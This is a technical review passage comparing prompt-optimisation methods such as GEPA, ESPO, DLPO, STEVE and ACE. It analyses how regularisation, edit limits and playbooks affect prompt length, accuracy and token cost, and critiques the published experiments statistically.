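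*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies both penalties to text by treating each sentence as a weight. Its version of L2 is a request to "simplify the overly complex and lengthy sentences" in the prompt. Its version of L1 is a request to delete a sentence only if the optimiser is certain that it has no effect or does harm. Unlike the numerical penalties, these requests have no λ and DLPO computes no penalty from them, so the optimiser decides how much to cut. Requiring certainty also favours keeping sentences, because a model can seldom tell from reading a sentence that it has no effect.

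To isolate the effect of the two requests, Peng and colleagues optimised prompts on GSM8K with and without them, six times each, with GPT-4o mini as the target model. With the requests, accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.0% on GSM8K and also rose on three test sets that the optimiser had not seen: from 55.0% to 55.9% on BigGSM (harder problems in the style of GSM8K), from 67.9% to 70.5% on MATH, and from 81.0% to 87.2% on Object Counting. The 6.2-point gain on Object Counting is the least certain, because accuracy on that set had a standard deviation of 9 to 14 points between runs in similar experiments with 50 training questions. If it was 13 points here, the standard error of the difference would be 13 × √(2/6), or about 7.5 points.

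Peng and colleagues don't report prompt lengths, but the final prompts they print suggest that the requests left plenty of redundant text. With the textual regularisation switched on, one prompt for MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, has about 230 words and mentions units twelve times.

### ESPO's four kinds of draft

ESPO combines requests to cut with requests to add. Liu and colleagues first have a model sort all the training errors into three to seven patterns. The optimiser then writes one or two drafts under each of four instructions:

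- **Diagnostic revision:** revise the prompt to address the root cause of each pattern.
- **Consolidation:** merge redundant rules and tighten the language. "The result must not be longer than the original."
- **Ablation:** find rules that may apply too often, and "soften or remove them".
- **Factual injection:** extract specialist knowledge from the errors and add it to the prompt.

Two more rounds combine the best drafts and address the remaining errors. The program keeps at most ten candidates, breaking ties in score in favour of the shorter prompt. It chooses the final prompt by the vote over 20 resamples that Liu and colleagues also tested in GEPA, and breaks ties the same way.

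Liu and colleagues point out that ESPO has no explicit length penalty. Its tie-breaks could still matter a good deal, because a score based on 30 validation examples can take only 31 values. The first drafts from all four strategies scored exactly 80% on ScoNe, and three of the four tied on GSM8K. TextGrad and GEPA would reject a rewrite that merely drops a useless rule, but in ESPO such a rewrite can win a tie because it is shorter.

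A strategy's name is a poor guide to the length of its drafts. When Liu and colleagues used five resamples or fewer on the tweet task, ESPO chose an ablation draft of 1,214 characters, twice as long as the prompt whose rules it was meant to soften or remove. Softening a rule can lengthen a prompt by adding exceptions. The length limit on consolidation drafts also holds only if the optimiser follows it, because the published algorithm has no step that checks their length.

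### Which part of ESPO shortens the prompt?

Neither the full diagnosis nor the resampling vote shortened GEPA's prompts much. Adding the four strategies alone lengthened them slightly, from 1,878 to 1,924 characters, and raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%. ESPO, which has all three components, nearly halved the length. Liu and colleagues conclude that shortening prompts requires all three.

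That doesn't quite follow. They give no average lengths for pairs of components, and ESPO differs from GEPA in other ways that could shorten prompts, including its tie-breaks and small number of rewriting rounds. Their tests on the tweet task, which changed one ESPO setting at a time, also suggest a simpler explanation.

| Setting | Prompt length (characters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full ESPO: four strategies, 20 resamples | 774 | 74.8% |
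| One strategy | 806 | 72.2% |
| Two strategies | 922 | 70.0% |
| Three strategies | 1,134 | 75.0% |
| One resample | 1,214 | 73.8% |
| Ten resamples | 958 | 74.0% |

The prompt was almost as short with one strategy as with four, so consolidation and ablation drafts may be unnecessary for brevity, at least on this task. The number of resamples made a bigger difference, but each row is only one prompt from one task.

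A separate ablation on the same task compared accuracy with GEPA's 68.6%. The diagnosis alone added 2.0 points, the vote alone added 3.6, the four strategies alone lost 1.2, and all three together added 6.2. Liu and colleagues explain the loss by arguing that more varied drafts do harm when selection is unreliable. But the loss amounts to six tweets out of 500, and the four strategies alone improved average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

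Judging by their descriptions, three configurations also appear in both the ablation and the settings test, but their accuracies differ between the two by 1.4, 3.2 and 3.4 points. If nominally identical set-ups can differ that much, the smaller effects in the ablation are weak evidence of which component matters.

### GEPA with a length cap

Liu and colleagues also tested whether ESPO's advantage came simply from shorter prompts. They instructed GEPA to write compactly and capped its prompts at 1.2 times the length of the starting prompt. The capped version's prompts averaged 1,171 characters, 38% shorter than ordinary GEPA's, and its average accuracy was 71.00%, compared with 70.91% for ordinary GEPA.

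However, the published lengths don't match the stated cap. All lengths below are in characters, and the last two columns compare capped GEPA with ordinary GEPA.

| Task | Starting prompt | Stated cap | Capped GEPA | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 609 | 731 | 740 | −42% | +2.4 points |
| MMLU | 57 | 68 | 663 | −43% | −0.2 |
| GSM8K | 110 | 132 | 660 | 0% | −0.2 |
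| HotpotQA | 89 | 107 | 751 | −74% | −4.2 |
| ScoNe | 381 | 457 | 1,171 | −40% | +1.8 |
| HoVer | 187 | 224 | 2,311 | −16% | +0.6 |
| PUPA | 67 | 80 | 1,904 | −24% | +0.4 |

Every prompt exceeds the cap. The tweet prompt is over by only nine characters, but the PUPA prompt is 28 times as long as its starting prompt. With the starting prompts that Liu and colleagues list for their other target models, the GSM8K, HotpotQA and ScoNe prompts would fall under the cap, but those for the other four tasks would still exceed it. The program may have measured length differently or not strictly enforced the cap. Either way, the experiment tested moderate pressure to be brief, since an enforced limit of 80 characters on PUPA would have left room for about a dozen words.

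Liu and colleagues present the result as a failure because the cap did not make GEPA more accurate. But for someone who wants cheaper prompts, a 38% reduction with no loss of average accuracy is a success. The best evidence of harm is the drop in HotpotQA accuracy from 44.0% to 39.8%, which they attribute to GEPA discarding rules indiscriminately. Their explanation is plausible, because the HotpotQA prompt shrank the most. However, the drop comes from a single run and could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two independent scores on 500 questions is about 3 points.

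The test does support their view that ESPO's accuracy comes from more than brevity. Without HoVer and PUPA, where capped GEPA's prompts stayed long, the two methods' prompts were similar in length, but ESPO was more accurate. Capped GEPA averaged 797 characters and 76.7% accuracy, while ESPO averaged 866 characters and 80.1%.

Liu and colleagues also started the optimisers from good prompts. They report that GEPA then kept adding marginal rules while accuracy stagnated. However, they give no lengths for this test, and GEPA's average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 71.1%, compared with 75.9% for ESPO.

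### Compressing a prompt that has stopped improving

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents GRACE, a method that lets a prompt grow and then compresses it. In an ordinary step, GRACE gives the optimiser three questions that the target model got wrong and three that it got right, and instructs it to fix the errors while preserving what worked. GRACE adopts the new prompt only if it scores higher on validation data. After five rejections in a row, it instead instructs the optimiser to merge or remove redundant text and replace rules about particular cases with general guidance.

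Under GRACE's published update rule, the compressed prompt replaces the current one even if it doesn't score higher, so a harmless deletion isn't rejected for failing to improve the score. A bad compression needn't spoil the final result, because GRACE returns the prompt with the best validation score from the whole run.

Shi and colleagues show parts of a run on CommitmentBank, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. Three accepted rewrites raised the score from 89.3% to 94.6%. Later drafts added finer distinctions between fact and opinion. They scored 92.9% and 91.1% and failed the check. Compression then cut the main instructions from 28 words to 20 and kept the score at 94.6%. Four steps later, a new version reached 96.4%.

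These scores are all multiples of 1/56, so the validation set probably had 56 examples. If so, the new peak was one more correct answer than the old one. The optimiser cut a reference to conditional clauses when it compressed the prompt, but the best prompt refers to conditional statements again.

The ablation used TREC, a task of sorting questions by type. Without compression, accuracy improved early and then fluctuated while the prompt kept growing. Later peaks tended to be higher with compression. When the program adopted every rewrite without checking it, accuracy rose quickly and then stalled repeatedly. Accuracy often peaked when the prompt was longest, so some of the added text was probably useful. Shi and colleagues compress prompts mainly to give the search a fresh start, and treat shorter prompts as a means to better accuracy.

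*TextReg* responds to growth as soon as it happens. After each rewrite, the program compares the new prompt's token count with the previous one. If the count has risen by more than a set percentage, the next rewrite comes with a request to compress. A separate model call judges whether the rules have become narrower and, if so, triggers a request to generalise them. The reasoning behind this uses a measure of inefficiency:

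inefficiency = prompt tokens × (1 − average scope)

Scope measures how widely a rule applies, from 0 to 1. A 300-token prompt scores 120 if its rules have an average scope of 0.6, and 30 if they average 0.9. A prompt with only universal rules would score zero at any length, even if it contained the same rule three times.

The program never calculates this figure, because nobody can measure scope directly. The paper's formula adds λ times the inefficiency to the error, as numerical regularisation would, but the researchers call it a conceptual objective. The program measures only the token count, one step at a time. With a threshold of 10%, for example, a prompt that grew by 9% in each of twelve steps would almost triple in length without triggering compression.

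### Limits on the size of an edit

DLPO also has a textual learning rate, R. Just as a numerical learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, R controls how many sentences the optimiser may add, delete or modify in one step. Peng and colleagues describe R as an upper limit, but their instruction is to "make R update(s) to the original sentences and keep the other unchanged". An optimiser that follows this literally will make R changes even if the prompt needs none. Additions and deletions count equally towards R. In their worked example, with R set to 4, the optimiser adds two sentences, modifies one and deletes one.

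Textual dropout is a looser analogy to its numerical counterpart, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. DLPO picks a random share of the prompt's sentences and tells the optimiser that they "need to remain unchanged". With ten sentences and a rate of 0.3, three are fixed for that step. The target model still reads them, and the optimiser can't delete them even if they are useless.

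Peng and colleagues tested the learning rate and dropout together and found that accuracy varied less during optimisation. Their recommended recipe replaces both with a learning rate that starts between 25 and 60 and falls by one per step. Above ten, the optimiser is encouraged to make "transformative modifications". The limit on edits applies only once the rate is down to four. On MGSM, where the rate starts at 25 and the run lasts 25 steps, the optimiser is encouraged to make large changes for 15 steps and has its edits limited for only four.

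*Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) restricts where the optimiser may edit. Before each rewrite, the optimiser marks the parts of the prompt that need changing. Each marked span "should not entail more than 5 words", and the spans together must not cover a whole sentence. The optimiser then rewrites the prompt, focusing on those spans.

They added this step to three existing optimisers, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target model.

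| Optimiser | GSM8K | MultiArith | Steps to best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| APE | 77.7% → 78.0% | 93.2% → 96.2% | 2.5 → 4 |
| ProTeGi | 77.7% → 79.7% | 96.0% → 97.5% | 4 → 2 |
| PE2 | 78.7% → 80.6% | 97.0% → 97.5% | 2.5 → 2 |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Jain and Chowdhary also report an average gain of 2.3% on a larger set of reasoning tasks and 6% on an 8,000-token prompt from a commercial product. The restriction makes most sense for the commercial prompt, because a developer may want to change the instructions for one tool without disturbing the rest.

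The five-word limit applies to the text the optimiser marks for replacement, and the new text can be longer. In the paper's example, the optimiser starts with "Let's think step by step" and marks everything except the first word. The final prompt has 19 words, compared with 24 from unrestricted optimisation, and adds instructions to read the problem carefully and verify each calculation. The paper gives no average prompt lengths.

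### Protecting answers that are already correct

A limit on edits is only an indirect way to prevent damage, since one changed word can alter many answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, measure the damage instead. At each step, the optimiser writes three candidate prompts from a critique of four questions that the target model got wrong. The program then tests each candidate on those four and on 20 questions drawn from a pool that the original prompt answered correctly. It accepts the best candidate only if:

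improvement − λ × regression > 0

Improvement is the gain in accuracy on the four hard questions, and regression is any loss of accuracy on the other 20. The weight on regression, λ, starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 per step. If a candidate fixes one hard question, its improvement is 0.25. At the first step it can break three of the other 20 questions and still pass, because 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225, which is less than 0.25. By the twelfth step λ is 2.6, and the candidate can break only one.

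Xu and colleagues compare this rule to elastic weight consolidation, a numerical penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier tasks. Their rule multiplies a measured quantity by λ, which nothing in DLPO's textual regularisation does. But the rule is a pass-or-fail test, and it penalises lost answers rather than complexity, as L1 and L2 do.

The test is fairly lenient. On GSM8K, accuracy with the starting prompt was about 76%. At the first step, the rule would accept a rewrite that fixed a quarter of the errors but broke 15% of the correct answers, even though it would gain 6 points and lose 11. To rule out such losses, λ would have to be at least 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.2. Choosing the final prompt from all the accepted ones using separate validation data should catch some of these mistakes.

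Removing the test lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.1% on GSM8K, from 93.2% to 91.5% on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts), and from 95.7% to 92.2% on Object Counting. Each test set had 100 questions, so the average drop over three runs was about two to four questions. Changing the number of protected questions changed accuracy by similar amounts. Accuracy on Object Counting was 92.0% with five protected questions, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40. The drop at 40 may well be chance, because a larger sample should detect damage more reliably.

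STEVE's rule does not count tokens. A rewrite that only deletes a useless instruction fixes none of the hard questions, so it scores zero and fails. The rule can slow growth by rejecting harmful additions, but it can't reward pruning. In one example from Xu and colleagues, an unchecked prompt grew beyond 1,000 tokens while its accuracy fell from a peak of 88.9% to 73.2%. In another, a STEVE prompt with about 300 tokens reached 95.1% accuracy, but it was still several times as long as the starting prompts, which have about 30 words.

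Xu and colleagues also argue that critiques of correct answers are mostly noise. When they optimised from correct answers alone, accuracy stayed about the same on GSM8K and fell by nearly 2 points on the other two tasks. Mixing correct and incorrect answers did worse than using incorrect answers alone, but their three accuracies for the mixture are identical to those for ordinary TextGrad. If they reused the TextGrad results, the mixture run also lacked the acceptance test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correct answers.

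Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, found correct answers useful when the evaluator was asked what to preserve in the prompt. In their method, TRAS, the usual critique covers only the errors. A second call examines the correct answers, identifies which parts of the prompt were responsible, and tells the optimiser to leave those parts unchanged or strengthen them. TRAS adds this feedback only after three or four steps, to avoid preserving a poor starting prompt. It also samples each kind of feedback six times and summarises the results. The two findings are compatible, because asking what to preserve discourages the needless changes that come from asking how to improve a prompt that worked.

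Adding only the preservation signal to an existing optimiser, PromptAgent, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on all five tasks tested. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 64.0% to 68.9%. The signal also helped when Davari and colleagues moved prompts written for GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. On questions about a table of penguins, the old prompt scored 95.8% on the new model. Optimising the prompt further with PromptAgent alone lowered accuracy to 92.3%, apparently by overwriting useful instructions. With the preservation signal added, it reached 96.7%.

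This kind of regularisation pushes prompt length in the opposite direction to L1, because it marks what the optimiser should not delete. Davari and colleagues report no prompt lengths, but one optimised prompt they print grew from five words to about 165. It contains two nearly identical sentences about defining criteria for the primary cause of an event. If the target model answers correctly with both sentences in the prompt, a signal to keep whatever worked could easily preserve them.

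## Cases where longer prompts do better

Liu and colleagues criticise GEPA for writing prompts that are too long, whereas Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, criticise its emphasis on brevity. They argue that prompt optimisers, including GEPA, suffer from "brevity bias", a tendency to settle on short, generic instructions. In their view, such instructions leave out details that matter in specialised work, such as how a particular tool behaves or which mistakes are common. They think people often benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with a long, detailed text from which they can pick out what is relevant.

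### How ACE builds a playbook

Their method, ACE, gives the target model a "playbook", a list of short entries that each hold one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often it was marked helpful or harmful. ACE updates the playbook after each training question:

1. The target model attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt, and notes which entries helped or misled it.
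2. The evaluator examines the attempt and extracts lessons, refining them over as many as five rounds.
3. The optimiser turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, adds the entries to the playbook and updates the counters.

To remove duplicates, the program converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merges entries whose embeddings are close. It can do this after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. ACE's optimiser writes only the new entries, so it can't drop an old instruction the way a full rewrite by TextGrad or GEPA can.

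### Results against GEPA

AppWorld, ACE's main test, has an agent write code to operate simulated apps such as email, music and payments. The AppWorld average below combines the share of single tasks the agent completes and the share of groups of related tasks it completes, on an ordinary and a harder test set. FiNER has a model label items in financial reports with one of 139 types. The target model was DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scores are percentages.

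| Task | No optimisation | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (agent tasks) | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| FiNER (financial labels) | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 |
| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 |
| BIRD-SQL (database queries) | 47.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 |

ACE's lead on AppWorld is 13.0 points, although the paper's text gives it as 11.9. Across the two finance tasks, ACE averaged 81.9% and GEPA 72.5%. ACE also led with GPT-5.1, by 4 points on AppWorld's ordinary tasks and 9 points on finance.

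The 14-point lead on Formula is unlikely to be due to chance. All the Formula scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions, and the lead would then be about 3.5 standard errors. The lead on FiNER is less certain. Zhang and colleagues varied how similar two entries had to be before ACE merged them, and FiNER accuracy was 77.0% at a threshold of 50%, 73.9% at 70% and 78.6% at 90%. The dip at 70% has no obvious explanation, so accuracy may vary between runs by several points, about as much as ACE's lead over GEPA.

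ACE and GEPA differ in much more than the length of their prompts, so these comparisons can't show that length itself helped. A test of playbook size on FiNER isolates length better. With the playbook capped at 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, accuracy was 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3%. If the playbooks grew to fill the space, the last 90,000 tokens didn't improve accuracy. The smallest cap is still about twenty times the length of GEPA's average prompt in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The test included no smaller cap, so a playbook of 1,000 tokens might have done as well or much worse.

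### Context collapse

*Agentic Context Engineering* also criticises methods that rewrite a long text as a whole. Its example is Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model keeps notes on past tasks and rewrites all of them at each update. On AppWorld, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Nobody had asked for a shorter text here, whereas in CROP a brevity critique removed useful instructions from some prompts.

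One step removed more than 99% of the notes, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. The three percentages match 112, 96 and 107 successes on the 168 tasks of AppWorld's ordinary test set. At that sample size, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 5 points. The 9.5-point fall therefore suggests a real loss of accuracy but doesn't establish one, and the gap between the collapsed notes and no notes could easily be due to chance.

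The example also provides little evidence about GEPA. Dynamic Cheatsheet adopts each new version without testing it, but GEPA scores every rewrite and would probably have rejected this one.

An ablation provides better evidence that whole rewrites do harm. ACE averaged 70.3% on AppWorld's ordinary tasks with itemised additions, but 56.9% when the researchers turned them off, only 3.6 points above the agent without a playbook. Most of ACE's gain on these tasks therefore depended on how it updated the playbook.

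### What short prompts leave out

As evidence of brevity bias, Zhang and colleagues cite *The Prompt Alchemist* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on optimising prompts for writing unit tests, the small programs that check whether software works. The paper includes four prompts that OPRO produced, each a one-sentence request to create unit tests for some Java classes. Gao and colleagues say the problem is a lack of variety, because the search kept rephrasing the same sentence and got stuck.

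OPRO doesn't analyse the target model's errors, so it has little to add to a short prompt. This is a different problem from a drift towards brevity. The study did not include GEPA, which does analyse those errors.

The study does show that missing facts can make the tests worse. In one example, without the names of the usable subclasses, the model tried to create an object from an abstract class, which Java doesn't allow. MAPS, Gao and colleagues' method, looks up such facts in the project's code and adds them to the prompt. With ChatGPT, the tests covered 53.8% of the lines of code with this step and 44.2% without it. Leaving it out lowered coverage by 5.2 percentage points with Llama 3.1 and 3.4 with Qwen2.

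MAPS looks up these facts for each piece of code, so the result is better evidence for including relevant information than for using a long permanent prompt. For the permanent part, Gao and colleagues had the model condense each lesson from past errors into one sentence, because they feared that a long prompt would lower performance.

In *Textual User Taste*, Spotify's longest handwritten prompt did best on factuality and coherence but not on specificity. The prompts also differed in their examples, tone and safety guidance, so length may not explain the results. Spotify then compressed a prompt with LLMLingua, a tool that deletes words carrying little information.

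| Prompt length (tokens) | Factuality (out of 10) | Outputs in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,800 | 8.66 | 100% |
| 3,428 | 8.61 | 100% |
| 1,803 | 7.80 | 73.1% |
| 1,202 | 3.31 | 16.5% |

Half of the prompt was unnecessary, but cutting more than that broke it. A good prompt for the task can still be shorter than 3,400 tokens, since the one from MIPROv2 had only about 2,000. Deleting words from instructions can make them unintelligible, whereas an optimiser can write shorter instructions that still make sense.

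### Later tests of ACE

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which had no rival method to promote, found much less consistent results when it tested ACE again. It compared ACE with GEPA on three small models and five tasks, with five runs of each. GEPA scored higher in 11 of the 15 model-task combinations. On AppWorld, GEPA scored higher with Qwen3 8B (23.3% against 18.9%) and Gemma 4 E4B (28.8% against 26.1%), but lower with Ministral 3 8B (24.3% against 30.6%). Small models may write poor lessons or struggle to use a long list of them. ACE's inventors also saw smaller gains with a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B.

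Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, used larger open models and grew three playbooks in each of 11 settings, where a setting was a combination of model, benchmark and feedback type. Average task success was 51.2% with the playbooks and 54.4% without them, but the effect of individual playbooks varied widely. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household chores, one playbook raised Qwen3.8 27B from 74.9% to 97.5%. On AppWorld, another lowered the same model from 78.4% to 8.7%. In some settings, changing only the order of the training tasks was enough to produce a harmful playbook instead of a helpful one.

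Much of the harm on AppWorld came from rules telling the agent always to submit an answer when it finished a task, although many tasks don't call for one. On those tasks, Qwen3.8 27B submitted an answer 69.0% of the time with a group of such rules in the prompt, compared with 37.5% without them. The evaluator, which was given only whether each task had passed or failed, had marked one of these rules helpful 123 times and harmful zero times. When it was given the result of each check, it wrote no such rules, and the model's average score with a playbook was 57.1% instead of 19.2%, still well below the 78.4% it scored without a playbook.

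ACE's counters are a poor guide to what belongs in a playbook. Across 81 groups of entries, Pham and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.21 between a group's number of helpful marks and its measured effect on success.

They replaced the counters with an experiment. Their method divides a playbook into eight groups of related entries and includes each group at random in about half of the practice attempts. It estimates each group's effect by comparing success rates with and without that group. It keeps the groups that help, up to 40% of the playbook's tokens, then uses fresh practice attempts to choose among the shortened playbooks, the whole ones and no playbook. This raised average success to 67.2% while using 60% as many tokens as the whole playbooks. Choosing the best whole playbook, or none, reached 66.1% with 78% as many tokens. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad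 playbooks, and the pruning mainly saved tokens.

Two other groups found that a playbook can grow until it stops working. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used FiNER to test a version of ACE whose optimiser could only add entries. After 1,000 steps the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. By then validation accuracy had fallen to 6.9% from a peak of 57.0% at step 150, largely because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) report that on TRACE, a sequence of varied tasks, ACE's playbook outgrew Claude Haiku 4.5's 200,000-token context window and the average score fell from 0.637 to 0.047. On τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer requests under a fixed set of policies, ACE raised the score slightly, from 35.2% to 37.0%.

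Both papers propose competitors to ACE. ACE's design also includes a limit at which it merges and prunes entries, and a working limit should have prevented the overflow. The failures are stronger evidence against unlimited growth than against a 10,000-token playbook.

### How far the two camps disagree

Part of the dispute about GEPA is over what to compare it with. Its prompts averaged roughly 470 tokens in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which is long compared with a one-line instruction. But ACE, which gives the model a playbook, added about 13,600 tokens to each call on AppWorld.

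The two groups also test on different kinds of task. In most of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, such as tweet sentiment and school maths, the model needs only the question or common knowledge, so a prompt can add little beyond a method and an answer format. An agent on AppWorld needs details of how each app's interface behaves, and a model labelling financial reports needs the boundaries between 139 categories. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction, writing that HotpotQA often benefits more from concise instructions and that the number puzzle Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule.

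The later tests partly support this division. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, ACE lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the self-contained maths problems of MATH-500 by 7.3 points and Ministral's by 3.0, though it raised Gemma's by 1.6. But ACE also failed to help two of the three models on AppWorld, where stored facts should matter most. Even when a task needs facts, a playbook evidently helps only if it contains the right ones and the model can use them. HotpotQA doesn't fit the division neatly either, because GEPA lost more accuracy on it than on any other task when Liu and colleagues capped GEPA's prompts.

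Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, criticise GEPA for brevity and ACE for verbosity. Their method lets an agent decide how to build and organise the added text for each task. The resulting texts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, which suggests that a length suited to one task could be far too long or too short for another.

### What a playbook costs to use

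*Agentic Context Engineering* reports response length and token use for each AppWorld task. A task takes about 15 calls, and the figures below are totals over all of a task's calls.

| Tokens per task | No optimisation | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 171,628 | 168,504 | 366,395 |
| Output | 1,811 | 1,572 | 1,692 |

ACE more than doubled the agent's input without making its responses much longer. The agent wrote 7% less than it did without a playbook and 8% more than with GEPA's prompt. Advocates of long prompts offer no evidence here that long responses are better.

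On maths problems, too, a prompt can improve accuracy while shortening the response. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt for MATH-500 that raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. The prompt included an instruction to output only the boxed answer, so the model no longer wrote an explanation after reasoning, and the average time per problem fell from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds.

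Most of ACE's cost therefore comes from input tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that caching makes this affordable. In their test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache, which reduced the input bill by 82.6%. But that saving is relative to ACE without caching, and much of GEPA's input would be cached too. If both methods had the same share of cached input, a task would cost about 11.1 cents with ACE and 5.9 cents with GEPA, at prices of $2 per million uncached input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

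ACE completed 76.2% of AppWorld's ordinary tasks and GEPA 64.9%, so each extra task ACE completed would cost about 46 cents. This estimate uses token counts from a run with a single pass through the training tasks. The true cost could be higher, because the playbook behind the 76.2% may have been longer than the one in that run.

ACE recovers some of this cost during optimisation. It used 39 million input tokens to GEPA's 204 million, mainly because it doesn't test every draft on a validation set. At the same prices without caching, optimisation would cost about $82 with ACE and $427 with GEPA. The agent's higher running costs would use up that saving after about 870 tasks, or about 1,100 if caching applied throughout. Beyond that point ACE costs more in total and is worth the money only if a completed task is worth more than the extra tokens needed to get it.
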